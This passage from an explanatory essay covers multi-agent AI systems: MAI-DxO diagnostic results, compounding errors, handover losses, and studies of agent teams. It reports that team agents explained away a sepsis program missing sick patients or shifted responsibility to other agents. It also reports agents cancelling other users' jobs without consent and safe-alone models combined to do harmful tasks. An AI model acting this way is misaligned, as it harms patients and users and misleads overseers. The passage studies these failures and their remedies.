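Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short summary of the patient. A separate model held the full case file and revealed a finding only when the panel requested it. If the panel ordered a test that wasn't in the file, this model generated a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis.

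| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 doctors were all generalists, who in practice would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They couldn't use search engines, language models or other outside resources, partly because the answers were online. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, which were, if anything, slightly easier for the AI systems than the full set.

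The doctors averaged 20% and the best scored 41%, although Suleyman writes that doctors "max out at about 20%" and need many more expensive tests. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors, while the budget version beat them on both accuracy and cost. None of the patients in the test were healthy, so it can't show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

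Most of the advantage over the doctors came from o3 itself. A single panel without a budget cut costs by 40% but raised o3's accuracy by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. Combining several panels raised accuracy by 6.9 points. Nori and colleagues attribute the strong results to leading models combining a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. MAI-DxO is therefore better evidence for general models than for narrow ones.

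MAI-DxO is narrow only in how it uses o3. It has a clear goal and can take only three kinds of action, which limits its side effects. But o3 is still a general model, so a hospital would have to rely on confinement to keep it to diagnosis. The five doctors also share o3's gaps in knowledge, so if o3 has never learned about a rare disease, Dr. Challenger won't suggest it either.

### When every part passes its test

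Small failure rates add up when a job has many steps. If a job takes 20 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

of the time. For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Adding checks can help. If a checker catches and repairs nine out of ten failures at each step, the success rate per step rises to 99.9% and the whole job succeeds about 98% of the time.

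Errors that several parts share are not always harmful. If all 20 steps failed on the same 1% of requests, the whole job would still succeed 99% of the time. Shared errors do more damage when one part is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose three models vote on an answer and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from a shared blind spot, where the majority is always wrong, and the rest are independent, the figure rises to about 5.8%. If the models always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help at all.

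Agents can also make similar choices when a task requires different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups of nine agents. To complete all eight jobs, a group had to send at least six requests to one resource and at least two to another. The researchers gave the agents in a group either one shared random number or a different number each. The overall share of requests sent to the first resource was nearly the same in both cases, but when agents had different numbers, nine groups split their requests well enough to complete every job.

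Drexler's remedy is to use varied parts, but models with different labels aren't necessarily varied. The 14 medical models in the hospital robot study, for example, all came from a few families of general models. A "cardiology model" and a "pharmacy model" built on the same general model could easily share blind spots.

A goal can also get lost when one part hands work to another. In Drexler's engineering system, the part that generates designs receives only the specification. If the user says the aircraft must be quiet because it will fly over a school, but the specification doesn't mention noise, the generator might accept a louder engine to save fuel. The same thing happens in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where a system sacrifices whatever its proxy omits. Every later part could pass its own test, and the aircraft would still be too loud for the user.

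Paliskara and colleagues measured this kind of loss. In one of their settings, agents for groups of 4, 8 or 16 people, one agent per person, worked on a shared food order or booking. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, the request either came from the ordering agent's own user or was sent to that agent by other agents. But when the agent placed the order, the request was in its context (the text it could draw on) in only 47% to 67% of runs. Messages could still be waiting while the agent acted.

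The group honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in view, and 19% to 36% when it wasn't. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a simple software check that stopped agents from checking out with unread messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% in an ordinary rerun. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

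People can also deliberately exploit combinations of models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Erik Jones and colleagues combined models that were each safe alone. Together, the models completed harmful tasks that none could do reliably by itself, so testing each model separately for dangerous abilities would have missed the risk.

### Teams that share a goal

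Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether a well-behaved model stays well behaved when copies of it work as a team. In one task, a single agent or a team had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They told the agents that missing a case was fatal, and that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. These goals couldn't both be met, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

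In the team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave each to a different coder, and the coders couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models.

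The pattern didn't hold on another task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's ability or from its results on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data. When they noticed that the program was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it, and some explained the problem away or said that another agent should deal with it. Operators often want agents to stay within their assigned jobs, but here it meant that no agent took responsibility for the patients.

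The table gives each arrangement's gain in safety over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. For the news task, safety is the share of recommended articles that aren't misinformation.

| | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
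| Team with both a document and a lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The most reliable remedy was to use both a safety document and a safety lead. The manager wrote the document, which set out what the whole program had to achieve. The safety lead was one coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible didn't close the sepsis gap either.

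Differences in testing, noticing and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but only 16% of its advantage on the news recommendation task. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so even the larger figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis results, but something else must explain most of the gap on the news task.

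The safety lead is an awkward remedy for anyone who wants to avoid general agents, because it has to understand the whole system and be able to change any part of it. That brings back some of the broad knowledge and power that dividing the work was supposed to prevent.

### A separate agent for each user

Agents that serve different people may not share a goal. Paliskara and colleagues compared two arrangements, a team in which each user had their own agent and a single coordinator that served everyone. They tested up to five models in four settings, and the coordinator produced better results for the group in all four.

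In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The researchers explained how much their own jobs mattered, and the agents had to decide which jobs to run. With Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or scaled down other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better group results than other runs of the same scenario, but a better group result does little for a researcher whose job another person's agent has stopped.

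In a simulated clinic, each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment in a full calendar, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. When each patient's information arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol's coordinator succeeded 92.6% of the time and its team 56.9%. When it arrived in a single call, the coordinator succeeded 96.8% of the time and the team 92.8%. This fits the idea that handovers cause failures, but missing information wasn't the only problem, since Opus 5's team often had all the facts and still booked the patient for a later day.

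Clearer instructions fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to act on information from other callers, to book before ending the call and not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a coordinator without these instructions. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let the Claude teams overtake their coordinators when there were four or eight users.

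These remedies require someone in charge of the whole system. That requirement is reasonable for a clinic, but not for personal agents from different companies that meet on a booking site. George Hotz's plan for AI that always works on its owner's behalf would have the same problem, since perfect loyalty to each owner wouldn't determine who gets the last appointment.

### How far the results apply to specialised models

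Both studies used general models. Srinivasan and colleagues put the same Claude model in every role, so only the agents' instructions, tools and tasks made them specialists. The results therefore apply most directly to products that confine general models to narrow roles, as MAI-DxO does. Even then, the gap may be larger or smaller for other companies' models.

The losses at handovers should also occur when the parts are trained from scratch or cut down to one task, because these losses depend on what information reaches each part and when. Diffusion of responsibility could become a worse problem. A general model that writes one module of a sepsis program can at least detect that the finished program is missing sick patients. A model trained only to format medical records couldn't, even if someone made it responsible, so a person or a broader model would have to check the whole system.

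Narrower parts would avoid some of the other failures. A system that only translates text can't cancel someone's job or invent an excuse for leaving a fault alone. Models trained on different data might also share fewer blind spots than copies of Claude. Neither study compared a group of separately trained specialised models with a single general model, so it is unclear whether these advantages would outweigh the loss of understanding. An operator would have to test the complete system on its intended task, and again after replacing any part.
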